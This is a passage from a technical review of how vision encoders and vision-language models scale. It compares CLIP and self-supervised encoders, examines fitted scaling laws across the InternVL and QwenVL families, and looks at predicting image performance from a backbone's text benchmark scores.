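Size can still determine whether a model benefits from new data. In *MetaCLIP 2*, which trains on captions from around the world, adding non-English pairs lowered English performance for models up to ViT-L/14, but not for ViT-H/14. Larger encoders don't always do better on other tasks, however. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), CLIP encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters had nearly the same accuracy on questions about images when trained on the same data for the same length of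 time.

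## Does the training objective decide when larger encoders stop helping?

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, by David Fan, Shengbang Tong and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested whether an encoder needs captions to work well inside a vision-language model. It compared CLIP encoders with self-supervised encoders of the same sizes, trained on the same images without the captions. The CLIP encoders gained almost nothing between 1 and 7 billion parameters, while the self-supervised encoders kept improving up to the largest size.

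The experiment is the most direct evidence that the training objective, the task a network is trained to perform, affects how much a larger encoder helps. It is weaker evidence that CLIP stops improving beyond some size.

### Two ways to learn from images alone

The self-supervised encoders used the objective of DINOv2, an earlier Meta model. In this method, called self-distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's recent weights. One part of the loss pushes the student's summary of one crop of an image towards the teacher's summary of a different crop. Another part trains the student to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Both networks could satisfy these losses by giving the same output for every image, so the method includes steps that keep the outputs spread out.

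Masked reconstruction is a simpler objective. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid about 75% of the patches in each image and gave the encoder only the rest. A small decoder network then predicted the missing pixels from the encoder's vectors. Because the encoder skips most patches, training is at least three times faster.

### The controlled comparison

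Fan and colleagues trained ViTs with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters for one pass over 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a web dataset built to reproduce the original CLIP data. The self-supervised models, called Web-DINO, were trained on the images alone, and the CLIP models were also trained on the captions. For each objective, the team used the published recipe for the largest existing model, unchanged, at every size.

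To test each encoder, they froze it and connected it through a small network to the same language model, Llama-3 8B Instruct. They trained the connecting network and the language model on a fixed set of examples, then measured accuracy on 16 benchmarks of questions about images. The table gives the average scores. Its last two columns show follow-up experiments, one with masked autoencoders (Web-MAE) and one with Web-DINO trained only on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet.

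| N, vision encoder | Web-DINO | CLIP | Web-MAE | Web-DINO, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0% | 52.3% | 49.2% | 46.4% |
| 2 billion | 50.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| 3 billion | 51.7% | 53.2% | 50.9% | 46.4% |
| 5 billion | 52.8% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 46.3% |
| 7 billion | 53.9% | 53.0% | – | – |

Web-DINO's five scores all fall within 0.15 points of a log-linear trend that rises by 1.7 points per doubling of parameter count. The CLIP scores rise by 0.9 points up to 3 billion parameters and then stop rising.

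The Web-DINO and CLIP curves cross between 3 and 5 billion parameters, much as the CLIP and MaMMUT curves cross when plotted against compute. Web-DINO leads by only 0.9 points at 7 billion, and chance could explain some of that, since there was only one model of each size and CLIP's average fell by 0.7 points between 3 and 5 billion. The difference in slope is much less likely to be due to chance, because Web-DINO gained 4.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, while CLIP gained 0.7.

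The benchmarks fall into four groups of four. The next table gives each group's average, calculated from the individual scores. "Vision-centric" questions depend mostly on seeing the picture accurately.

| Group | Web-DINO, 1B | Web-DINO, 7B | CLIP, 1B | CLIP, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.1% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Knowledge | 46.1% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 48.1% |
| Text and charts | 23.3% | 31.4% | 36.5% | 35.3% |
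| Vision-centric | 55.6% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 55.4% |

Almost three quarters of Web-DINO's improvement came from the text-and-chart and vision-centric benchmarks. On text and charts, it started 13 points behind CLIP, so it had more room to improve, and it was still behind at 7 billion parameters. On knowledge questions, models trained with either objective gained about the same amount from size. The vision-centric results are the strongest evidence for self-supervision, because the two 1-billion-parameter models started close together and only Web-DINO improved much.

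Fan and colleagues suspected that Web-DINO was learning to read from the signs, labels and documents in web images. To test this, they used a small vision-language model to pick out images of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the dataset. A 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO trained on this subset, with each image repeated nearly 80 times, averaged 53.7%. That is 2.9 points more than the same network trained on the full dataset, and almost as much as the 7-billion-parameter model scored. The 1-billion-parameter model gained only 0.4 points from the same filter. Choosing better images can therefore raise the average score about as much as making the network more than three times larger, at least on tests where a quarter of the questions involve text.

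### Objectives that improve on one test and not another

Masked autoencoders also improved with size, gaining 2.3 points between 1 and 5 billion parameters, compared with 3.8 for Web-DINO. The log-linear trend is therefore not limited to self-distillation, although the slope differs. Training became unstable as the masked autoencoders grew, so the team modified the original recipe by using a lower learning rate and increasing it more gradually at the start.

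The ImageNet column shows that self-supervision doesn't guarantee gains from size. With only 1.3 million images, the objective that had produced steady gains produced none. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) reports the same pattern for DINOv2 models trained on ImageNet. A ViT-g classified images no better than a ViT-L. On a test of matching corresponding points on two objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two cats, the ViT-g scored 47.2% even after three times as many training steps, compared with 47.3% for the ViT-L.

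Larger Web-DINO encoders improved log-linearly at answering questions, but their gains on older vision tests were modest, and some results got worse. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.7% at 1 billion parameters to 86.0% at 7 billion. When a linear classifier used the patch vectors to divide scenes into labelled regions, the quality score peaked at 50.6 with 2 billion parameters and fell to 49.1 with 7 billion, though it kept rising in a more elaborate version of the test. The error in estimating depth fell from 0.364 at 1 billion parameters to 0.348 at 3 billion, then rose to 0.380 at 7 billion.

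Siméoni and colleagues ran into this problem while training DINOv3. They explain that in long training runs with networks larger than about 300 million parameters, each patch's vector becomes more like the summary of the whole image and carries less information about its own location. In their 7-billion-parameter run, segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level, while ImageNet accuracy kept rising. Similarly, when the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO model processed 8 billion images in training instead of 2 billion, its average score on questions rose from 53.9% to 55.2%, but its linear segmentation score fell from 49.1 to 42.1.

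DINOv3 remedies this with Gram anchoring, which penalises the network when the similarities between patches in an image drift away from those computed by an earlier copy of the network, saved before the damage. This raised the segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 0.2 points. A small change to the objective can therefore sometimes repair a decline that comes with larger models or longer training.

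The final 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 scored 55.9 on segmentation, compared with 49.5 for the 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2. The gain can't be attributed to size alone, because the curated web dataset also grew from 142 million images to about 1.7 billion and the training recipe changed. The smaller DINOv3 models, all distilled from the 7-billion-parameter one, score 47.0 (S), 51.8 (B), 54.9 (L, with 300 million parameters) and 54.8 (H+, with 840 million). Since L scores nearly as high as its teacher, a network of that size can hold most of what the teacher learned about this task, though it may not have been able to learn it without distillation.

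### Why caption matching might use less capacity

A caption usually mentions only a few things in a picture. Once a CLIP model encodes enough of the image to pick out the right caption, encoding where a chair stands or how many windows a house has does little to reduce the loss. Self-distillation and masked reconstruction set a target for many separate patches of each image, which leaves more for a larger network to learn.

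This explanation fits the vision-centric scores, but Fan and colleagues did not test it. An experiment at Apple suggests that matching images to text may limit encoders more than training with language does. In *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (2024), Fini, Shukor and colleagues trained ViT-L encoders on the same 2 billion image-text pairs with different objectives, then attached them to a language model.

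| Objective | ImageNet, frozen encoder | Questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|
| Matching captions (CLIP) | 85.2% | 26.3% |
| Writing captions | 85.4% | 36.5% |
| Writing captions and predicting patches | 85.6% | 37.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training the model to write the caption word by word, which requires the encoder to capture the information needed for every word, not just enough to identify the right caption. Predicting patches added one more point. The comparison covers only one encoder size, so it can't show whether performance would plateau at different sizes under different objectives.

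### What the comparison leaves open

The CLIP and Web-DINO models saw the same number of images but received different amounts of training. CLIP used batches of 32,768 images and Web-DINO batches of 3,072, so one pass through the 2 billion images gave the CLIP models about 61,000 weight updates and the Web-DINO models about 650,000. Web-DINO's training method, DINOv2, also processes several crops of every image. Large batches are normal for CLIP, but 2 billion samples is less than a sixth of the 13 billion used to train the original CLIP.

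Longer training helps CLIP. Fan and colleagues tested an existing MetaCLIP model trained on 12.8 billion samples, and it averaged 54.8%, more than any CLIP model in the controlled comparison, so CLIP can score above the plateau of about 53%. The team also trained 7-billion-parameter CLIP models for longer, and Web-DINO still had the higher average when both had been trained on the same number of images. They varied the training length only at that size, so it is unknown whether CLIP's average would still be flat between 3 and 7 billion parameters after 10 billion samples.

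The training objective may not decide when larger encoders stop helping. When Fini and colleagues trained encoders of four sizes for different lengths of time, the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones on small compute budgets but overtook them on larger budgets. Performance could plateau across a set of large CLIP models for the same reason, if all of them have seen too few samples.

Using the same recipe for every model rules out differences in training, but it may put larger models at a disadvantage. Large networks often need a lower learning rate, as with the unstable masked autoencoders, so a rate that suits a 1-billion-parameter CLIP model may hold back one with 7 billion. The scaling study of CLIP and MaMMUT avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate for every run. The size of the text encoder may matter too, since Char and colleagues found that the wrong size can lower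 a CLIP model's accuracy.

The fixed language model is a less convincing explanation for the plateau. *NaViL* (2025) reports that beyond a certain size, a larger vision encoder barely reduces a vision-language model's loss, and attributes this to the language model's limited capacity. Such a limit could have shrunk all the gains in Fan's comparison. But Web-DINO and the longer-trained MetaCLIP model both scored above 53% with the same 8-billion-parameter language model, so it can't have caused the CLIP models' plateau. Fan and colleagues expect similar results with other language models, but they tried only one.

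### The layer that the tester reads

All the encoders in the comparison passed the output of their final layer to the language model. The choice of layer can change the shape of a scaling curve, as AIM, an earlier family of encoders from Apple, shows. In *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained the AIM encoders to predict an image patch by patch in reading order, using the same settings for all sizes. They then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its vectors.

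| N | Images seen | ImageNet, last layer | ImageNet, best layer | Average of 15 tests, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2 billion | 78.5% | 79.4% | 75.6% |
| 1.2 billion | 5 billion | 80.6% | 82.3% | 76.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 5 billion | 82.2% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| 6.5 billion | 5 billion | 82.4% | 84.0% | 77.8% |

AIM nearly stops improving after 2.7 billion parameters when judged by its last layer, but its best-layer score on ImageNet rises by another 0.7 points. For the largest model, having the classifier read layer 20 of 32 instead of the last layer raises the average over the 15 tests from 77.8% to 79.6%. El-Nouby and colleagues saw no clear sign of saturation, which is a fair reading of the best-layer scores. Part of the gain from the first increase in model size comes from the extra training.

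*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in masked autoencoders. In a 32-layer ViT-H, the most useful vectors appear as early as layer 20. Yang, Li and colleagues suspect that the original decoder is too small to predict pixels well, so the encoder's last layers do part of the decoder's work. Their model, Pixio, has a deeper decoder and hides larger blocks of patches, so the network can't just copy from neighbouring ones. They trained a version with 5.4 billion parameters on 2 billion web images, then distilled it into an encoder with 631 million parameters. On indoor scenes, the distilled encoder's depth error was 0.268, compared with 0.465 for the original masked autoencoder of the same size.

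Better data and a larger teacher also contributed to that improvement, so it can't be credited to the new design alone. Still, it suggests that the Web-MAE curve, which was measured using the original design and its final layer, may understate how much masked reconstruction improves with model size.

### Other families and newer results

Apple used its captioning-and-patches objective to train a family of encoders, AIMv2. The four main models were all trained on 12 billion image-text pairs, so they test the effect of size better than most released families. As parameter count increased from 0.3 to 2.7 billion, ImageNet accuracy with a frozen encoder rose from 86.6% to 87.5%, 88.1% and 88.5%. With a fixed 8-billion-parameter language model, accuracy on questions about text in images rose from 53.6% to 55.5%, 56.8% and 58.2%. Training on captions clearly doesn't prevent encoders from improving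 with size in this range, but the largest AIMv2 model is just below the size at which Fan's CLIP models stopped improving.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained video encoders with an objective between the two self-supervised ones. The network predicts hidden parts of a clip, as a masked autoencoder does, but its targets are a teacher's vectors instead of pixels. The team made a series of cumulative changes and recorded the average accuracy on six classification tests. Growing the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, training on eleven times as many videos added 1.0, and training for longer added 0.8. Higher resolution and longer clips brought the total gain to 4.0. Encoder size contributed the most, but two sizes are too few to show whether the gains shrink as encoders grow.

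*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the self-supervised half. The team trained both its own method, JEM, and DINOv2 at three sizes from 300 million to 7 billion parameters. JEM applies its loss only to patches and has a term that preserves the similarities between them. Its average segmentation score improved with size and was higher than DINOv2's at every size. At 7 billion parameters it beat DINOv3 at labelling every object and region in a scene, with a twelfth of the data and no repair stage. This supports the idea that the objective affects what a large encoder gains on a particular kind of task. It is not evidence about CLIP, which the study did not train, and no one appears to have repeated Fan's CLIP series above 3 billion parameters.

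The main evidence against a CLIP plateau is EVA-CLIP, whose average zero-shot accuracy still rose by about one point per doubling of parameters from 5 to 18 billion. This is compatible with Fan's result because EVA-CLIP's models saw at least three times as many image-text pairs as Fan's and were tested mostly on classification. EVA-CLIP's masked-prediction stage, which comes before its caption training, may also have contributed to the gains.

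A plateau within one objective is also a poor guide to which encoder to use. After training on 8 billion images, the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO averaged 55.2% on Fan's benchmarks. Google's SigLIP, a caption-trained encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters, averaged 55.4% at the same image resolution after 45 billion samples.

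## Can one trend predict vision-language models from different families?

Fan and colleagues kept the language model fixed when they compared self-supervised and CLIP encoders, but released vision-language models (VLMs) differ in encoder, language backbone, training data and number of visual tokens (the vectors that carry an image into the backbone). Parameter count (N) alone has not predicted their accuracy across families. The best predictor so far is the backbone's performance on text benchmarks, which predicted accuracy across several families when one team trained all the models the same way.

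### Which parameters to count

Experiments that vary the sizes of a VLM's encoder and backbone separately show that a parameter in one is not equivalent to a parameter in the other. Total parameter count does not distinguish between them.

*NaViL* combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion, and trained them together on image captions. With a 600-million-parameter encoder, the loss fell log-linearly as the language model grew, whereas larger encoders brought shrinking gains, as described earlier.

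The team defined the best encoder for each language model as the smallest one for which doubling its size changed the loss by less than 1% of the loss with the 75-million-parameter encoder. The best encoder size increased with language model size, following a straight line on log-log axes. The direction of the trend is plausible, but its slope comes from only three language models, and a stricter threshold than 1% would favour larger encoders. If the result holds, a family that uses the same encoder with all its language models will follow a different curve from a family that enlarges the encoder along with the language model, even where their total parameter counts match.

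*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a November 2026 study from Meta and New York University, tested the value of the encoder's parameters more directly. The team trained every model from random weights on the same data. Some models had a vision encoder, while in the others, called encoder-free, a single linear layer passed the image patches to the backbone. The table compares different places to add 0.4 billion parameters to a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, with total training compute held equal. The scores are averages over 16 benchmarks of questions about images.

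| Where the extra 0.4 billion parameters go | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra parameters (encoder-free) | 39.0% |
| Separate vision encoder | 44.4% |
| Wider backbone | 38.6% |
| Deeper backbone | 38.7% |
| Vision-only modules in the first eight layers | 45.0% |
| Vision-only modules in the last eight layers | 35.1% |

The last five models all have about 2.1 billion parameters, but their scores differ by up to ten points. The wider and deeper backbones score lower partly because they train on fewer tokens under the equal-compute rule. Even when every model trained on the same number of tokens, a widened backbone needed about 0.8 billion additional parameters to match the encoder, which has half that many.

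The team then repeated the comparison with five backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, enlarging the encoder in proportion. At every size, the encoder-free models needed about three times as much compute to match the models with encoders. The two designs therefore improve at a similar rate but from different levels. A forecaster who knew the curve for one design could estimate the slope of the other, but would need to test at least one model of that other design to find its level.

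### Models trained on images and text from the start

Researchers call a VLM native when they train its vision and language parts together instead of joining two finished networks. Two careful studies of native models reached opposite conclusions about encoders, even though scaling laws might be expected to transfer more easily between models that don't inherit an encoder or backbone with an unknown history.

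In 2025, Shukor and colleagues fitted scaling laws to native models and found that encoder-free designs matched or slightly beat designs with an encoder, mainly at smaller sizes. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* traces its disagreement with this result largely to two of their decisions, one of which was to train the encoder with a learning rate at most a tenth of the backbone's. When the Meta team did the same with a 1-billion-parameter backbone, the score on image questions fell from 36.3% at the full rate to 32.8% at a tenth and 31.2% at a hundredth. The encoder-free model scored 31.0%, so the encoder's advantage almost disappeared at the lowest rate.

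The other decision was to fit the laws to the average of the losses on captions, plain text, and documents that mix text with images. An encoder can't affect the loss on plain text, and it barely affected the loss on mixed documents. In one comparison, models with and without an encoder had the same average loss but differed by 4.8 points on image questions. A smooth law for the average loss could therefore fit both designs well without predicting the difference that matters to someone choosing between them.

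The term "native training" is also used more loosely for the *NaViL* models, which start from a language model already trained on text. When started from random weights, the same network needed more than ten times as much image-text data to reach a similar loss. Both versions had the same parameter count, N, so no formula based only on N and the amount of image-text data could fit both.

### Separate terms for backbone size and visual tokens

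*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, an October 2026 study from Nanjing University, fitted a law to finished models from two well-known families. It covers 18 InternVL and 8 QwenVL models, with backbones of roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters. The team tested them on four benchmarks of detailed, high-resolution pictures, shrinking or enlarging each picture so that its longer side had a set length between 224 and 4,096 pixels. This produced 650 measurements, each the error of one model on one benchmark at one image size. The formula is

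error = E + A / N^α + B / R^β

N is the parameter count of the language backbone only, and R is the average number of visual tokens it receives. E is the floor. The formula has the same form as Chinchilla's, with visual tokens in place of training tokens. Because the two terms are added, enlarging the backbone reduces only the N term, and adding visual tokens reduces only the R term. A version that multiplied the two terms fitted clearly worse.

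N excludes the vision encoder, but the larger models in a series often also have a different encoder or training recipe. The backbone term therefore includes the effects of all these changes.

The team fitted the formula separately to 20 groups, each consisting of one model series on one benchmark. The fits use 100 constants, five per group, and explain about 90% of the variation in error, with a typical miss of 4.1 percentage points. When the team made all the groups share α and β but let each keep its own A, B and floor, the typical miss rose only to 4.3 points.

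That small increase might suggest that one trend fits both families, but prediction is a harder test. The team left out one backbone size at a time and predicted its errors from the other sizes. For sizes in the middle of the range, predictions were typically off by 4.5 points with separate exponents and 6.1 with shared ones. The shared version still needs a floor and two multipliers for each series, so it can't predict errors for a new family until someone has tested several of its models.

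### Do the two families agree about size?

The median exponent for backbone size, α, is 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for QwenVL. A tenfold larger backbone therefore reduces the backbone term by 35% for InternVL and 74% for QwenVL, a substantial difference when forecasting a larger model. The study concludes that the two families agree on capacity, its term for backbone size, but their α values are close only in comparison with their exponents for visual tokens, which differ far more.

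The medians also hide a lot of variation between benchmarks.

| Fitted α for backbone size | HR-Bench | MME-RealWorld | TreeBench | V* Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| InternVL3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.26 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.46 | 10 (limit) | 0.05 | 10 (limit) |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.76 | 10 (limit) | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The three InternVL series agree closely on HR-Bench, which tests the recognition of small details, but not on MME-RealWorld, a collection of real-world scenes. There, the InternVL2.5 fit has an exponent of 0.06 and a floor of almost zero, while the InternVL3.5 fit has an exponent of 1.20 and a floor of 46%. Most of the difference in exponents comes from the difference in floors. As with the ImageNet fits, quite different pairs of floor and exponent can describe similar scores.

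The fits allowed only exponents between 0.05 and 10, and three QwenVL groups, marked as limits in the table, reached 10. An exponent of 10 means that doubling the backbone's size divides the term by 1,024. In the Qwen2.5-VL fit for V* Bench, the term adds about one percentage point of error at 3 billion backbone parameters and practically nothing at 7 billion. On MME-RealWorld, it adds less than half a point at 3 billion. Some of the steepest exponents in the table therefore come from cases where backbone size made almost no difference.

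The QwenVL median of 0.59 excludes these three groups. Including them raises it to 0.78, which would mean that a tenfold larger backbone removes 83% of the term. Neither figure is precise. The team refitted the law to 500 random resamplings of the images, and for Qwen2.5-VL on HR-Bench the middle 95% of the exponents ran from 0.25 to 10. On TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning, the middle 95% covered the whole permitted range. Each QwenVL series has only four backbone sizes, which is too few to determine both an exponent and a floor.

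A larger exponent doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain, either. On HR-Bench, the backbone term for a 6.6-billion-parameter model is 31.2 percentage points in the InternVL3.5 fit and 3.6 in the Qwen3-VL fit. Making the backbone ten times larger would reduce this term by 8.9 points in the InternVL3.5 fit and 3.0 in the Qwen3-VL fit, although the Qwen3-VL exponent is five times as large.

### What counts as more visual input

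The median exponent β for visual tokens is 0.17 in QwenVL. In InternVL, nine of the twelve fits reach the upper limit of 10, and the other three lie between 3.9 and 4.9. An exponent of 10, taken literally, means that 22% more tokens would reduce the token term by 86%.

This happens because the models convert images into tokens differently. QwenVL resizes the whole picture and produces more tokens for larger pictures, so its token count varied at least 34-fold in every group. InternVL cuts the picture into as many as 12 square tiles and turns each into 256 tokens. The number of tiles depends mainly on the picture's proportions, not its size. Enlarging the longer side from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70% of questions, and the median group's token count varied by only 22%. InternVL's accuracy still improved because the tiles contained sharper detail. To fit this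 improvement to such a small change in token count, the formula needed a larger exponent.

The team confirmed this on V* Bench, where the models must find tiny objects in crowded scenes. They replaced the token count with the number of pixels of real detail that reach the model. In the three InternVL series, the formula then explained 94–96% of the variation, up from 52–59%, and no exponent for pixels reached its limit. For Qwen3-VL, token count remained the better measure. The two families may therefore need different measures of visual input before anyone can compare their exponents.

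Another experiment found that extra tokens help much more when the picture contains fine detail. It varied the number of tiles, and therefore tokens, given to InternVL3.5-8B. With the original V* Bench pictures, accuracy rose from 53.4% with the fewest tokens to 83.8% with the most. Shrinking the pictures to 224 pixels and then enlarging them again removes fine detail but not tokens. With these pictures, accuracy rose only from 46.1% to 52.9%.

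These problems affect the advice one can draw from the law. The cost of reading a prompt is roughly proportional to N and to R^0.77 in these models, and balancing the two error terms gives

best N ∝ cost^(β / (β + 0.77α))

The median QwenVL exponents imply that a tenfold larger budget per question should go into a backbone 1.9 times larger and 8.8 times as many visual tokens. For InternVL, the median α and the median of the three usable β values (4.66) imply a backbone 9.3 times larger and only 1.1 times as many tokens. But the 30-point gain in the tile experiment came from adding tokens alone. The InternVL split depends on an exponent distorted by the narrow range of token counts, and according to the study, its allocation rules apply only to the ranges tested.

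The law was more reliable for choosing among models and image sizes that already exist. The team held out one backbone size and one image size, fitted the law to the rest, and used it to pick the best held-out combination within a budget. On average, the error of these picks was 0.76 points higher than that of the best available choice. Simple rules, such as always taking the largest backbone within the budget, were 4.1 to 7.6 points worse than the best choice.

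A smooth token term may also fail for pictures full of text. In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the text-reading model DeepSeek-OCR on pictures with more and more characters. They shuffled blocks of text so that the model couldn't use meaning to guess what came next. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at first, then became erratic, then suddenly collapsed. Higher-resolution input, which produces more visual tokens, delayed the collapse.

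In the erratic range, moving the picture by a few pixels usually restored near-perfect reading, apparently because it changed where the patch boundaries cut through letters. After the collapse, moving the picture didn't help. Zhuang and colleagues also pasted short and long texts onto canvases of the same size, so the letters were equally small in both. The model still read the short texts better, which suggests the number of characters per token matters as well as legibility. The long texts also required much longer answers, so the language model could have caused some of the failures. The team reports similar transitions in InternVL3.5-8B and a Qwen2.5-VL model. A power law fitted to pictures with little text would not predict such a collapse.

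### Questions that stayed wrong

Average error can fall smoothly while many individual questions remain unsolved. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* tracked each question across all the backbone and image sizes of one model series, and called this record a trajectory. Average accuracy was above 90% in 20.0% of the 19,890 trajectories, between 20% and 90% in 49.4%, and below 20% in 30.7%.

Larger models may still be able to answer some of those 30.7% of questions, because a question that only the largest model answered correctly would also have a low average. In 32% of these trajectories, the probability given to the correct answer rose by more than 0.05 from the quarter of configurations that used the least compute to the quarter that used the most. In 28%, it fell by more than 0.05. Performance on individual questions can therefore get worse with scale, as it does on whole subtasks in cases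 of inverse scaling.

The team also applied a stricter definition to the 15,830 trajectories with enough data, requiring a low probability for the correct answer in the highest-compute configurations and almost no change with scale. Only 9.5% met it, or 8.2% after adjusting for guessing. This smaller group is better evidence of a limit, although its size depends on the chosen thresholds. However, 85% of the low-accuracy trajectories among the 15,830 still had accuracy below 20% in the highest-compute configurations, so most of these questions were not close to being solved.

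The families agree more on which questions are hard than on the exponents. On about 18% of the questions given to all five series, every series had an average accuracy below 20%. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, but this many shared failures suggest that the difficulty comes partly from the questions themselves.

The type of skill predicted the floor better than the type of scene did. The team sorted the questions by both and fitted the law to each combination, pooling all five series. The average floor was close to zero for reading text, 25% for counting and 43% for recognising attributes such as colour. Skill explained 37% of the variation in the floors and scene explained 8%, though skill explained more than scene in only about 82% of the resampled datasets. Forecasters might therefore do better to predict reading and counting scores separately than to predict one score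 for a mixed benchmark.

### Replacing size with text ability

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, removed most of the differences between released models by training the VLMs themselves. They trained more than 150 VLMs built on 34 language models from seven families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. All the VLMs used the same type of vision encoder, with about 0.4 billion parameters, and the same training recipe. They first trained a small connecting network on about 5 million examples, then the whole model on about 12 million more.

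Even with everything else in the experiment equal, parameter count predicted loss poorly. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B have nearly the same number of parameters, but the VLMs built on them had clearly different losses. The two language models had been pretrained on different amounts and kinds of text.

Li and colleagues therefore replaced N with a capability score, S, based on text benchmarks. They reduced more than 200 tests to 40 by dropping non-English tests, merging related ones and removing those that added little information. For each test, they subtracted the average score of all the language models from each model's score. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of test scores that vary most between models. The first three combinations accounted for over 95% of the variation. S is a weighted sum of a model's values on those three.

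The team chose the three weights so that S would predict the trained VLMs' results as well as possible. S is therefore a mix of text abilities fitted to image performance in this experiment, not a neutral measure of text ability.

For the training loss, their formula is

loss = E + A · e^(−αS) + B / D^β

D is the amount of image-text training data, in billions of tokens. Within a language-model family, S rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of C, the compute used to train on text. If S = c · ln C, then the exponential e^(−αS) equals C^(−αc), which is a power law in compute.

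The team compared this law with one based on N, using the Falcon3 and Llama-3.2 base models. Replacing N with S cut the average error of the fitted loss by 77%, from 0.0383 to 0.0087. However, the two families contain only six base models, and the weights inside S give the law based on S extra freedom to fit them. The comparison therefore shows only that one curve can fit both families when it uses S instead of N.

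### Predicting models left out of the fit

Accuracy is a stronger test, because the team fitted it on 32 language models and then predicted others. The formula is

accuracy = P₀ + A·S + (B₀ − B₁·S) · ln D

The A·S term gives a stronger language model a higher starting accuracy, but the model gains less from each increase in image-text data when B₁ is positive. The average error on the 32 models was 1.3 percentage points.

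Li and colleagues then predicted the accuracy of VLMs built on Qwen2.5-72B, which was larger than any language model in the fit. The fit included the later Qwen3 series but no Qwen2.5 models. After about 12.5 billion tokens of image-text training, the prediction was off by 1.92 points for the base model and 0.70 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

These errors are small compared with the predicted improvement. The language models with up to 8 billion parameters had S values of at most 0.34, while the 72-billion-parameter models were above 0.6. That difference corresponds to at least five points according to the fitted slopes, so the forecast was considerably better than guessing that the new model would only match the best small one. But the two targets are versions of the same language model, so they aren't two independent tests.

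The team also tried two simpler predictors, log N and the plain average of the text scores. Both followed the general trend but extrapolated noticeably worse to 72 billion parameters. Log N did worse because it gives almost the same prediction for every backbone of a given size. The plain average's weaker result suggests that the weights in S add information beyond which language model is better.

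The meaning of the weights is less clear. A test of matching brackets counted most strongly in favour of a model, and a test of evaluating logical expressions most strongly against it. But the logic test's weight turned positive in four of six refits in which the team changed the set of tests or left out a family. Nine of the 40 tests did not consistently count for or against a model. S can predict well even if its individual weights don't identify the abilities that help a model understand images.

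Overlap between the text and image tests could make the predictions look more accurate than they are, so the team removed every text test whose scores correlated above 0.9 with those of any image benchmark and fitted the law again. The average error on the 72-billion-parameter models, measured throughout their training, rose from 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the law kept most of its predictive power.

They also left out each of four families in turn (Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma-2) and predicted its results from the others. Most predictions followed the measured accuracies closely, with noticeable misses at a few points in training. This is the study's most relevant test, because a trend in N could not predict the results of a family it wasn't fitted to.

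Fitting each family separately still gave different constants. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how much accuracy rises when S rises by 0.1 after 12.5 billion tokens of training.

| Language-model family | A | B₁ | Gain in points per 0.1 of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.361 | 0.0455 | 2.5 |
| Gemma | 0.324 | 0.0451 | 2.1 |
| Falcon3 | 0.288 | 0.0133 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 | 0.246 | 0.0219 | 1.9 |

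The values of A suggest that text ability contributes almost 50% more in Llama than in Qwen3, but Llama's larger B₁ offsets part of this advantage. The remaining differences are moderate, and some may be noise, since the Llama and Gemma fits are each based on four language models. One law approximately fits all the families, with larger errors for models whose S is further from the average.

### What a forecaster gains

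To use this law, a forecaster must already know the new language model's text scores. If the model exists, getting those scores takes little compute, because text benchmarks only require running it. By contrast, the full set of experiments took 25,000 GPU-days, or up to about 170 per VLM on average. A developer choosing among 20 available backbones could test them all on text, predict their accuracy on images, and train VLMs on the best two or three.

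The law is much less useful for a language model that nobody has trained yet, because the forecaster would first have to predict the model's text scores. The relationship between compute and those scores has a different slope and starting level in each family, and Li and colleagues include these family-specific constants in their derivation. Their law removes much of the difference between families when text scores are used to predict performance on images, but forecasters must still account for family when predicting text scores from model size.

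The constants were also fitted using one encoder and one training recipe. In the encoder-free comparison, changing only where the vision parameters were located changed accuracy by far more than the 1.92-point error of the 72B forecast. A developer with a different design would have to train several VLMs to refit the law before relying on it.

The link between text and image ability is looser among released models, whose recipes differ. Li and colleagues compared 17 VLMs on a public leaderboard with the language models inside them. The rank correlation between average text and image scores was 0.79, and each extra point on text was associated with about 0.23 extra points on images. Text scores are therefore a useful first filter, but a VLM whose language model leads by ten points on text would be expected to lead by only about 2.3 points on images, and a better encoder or dataset could easily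 reverse that lead.

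## Does theory predict the same exponent for every family?

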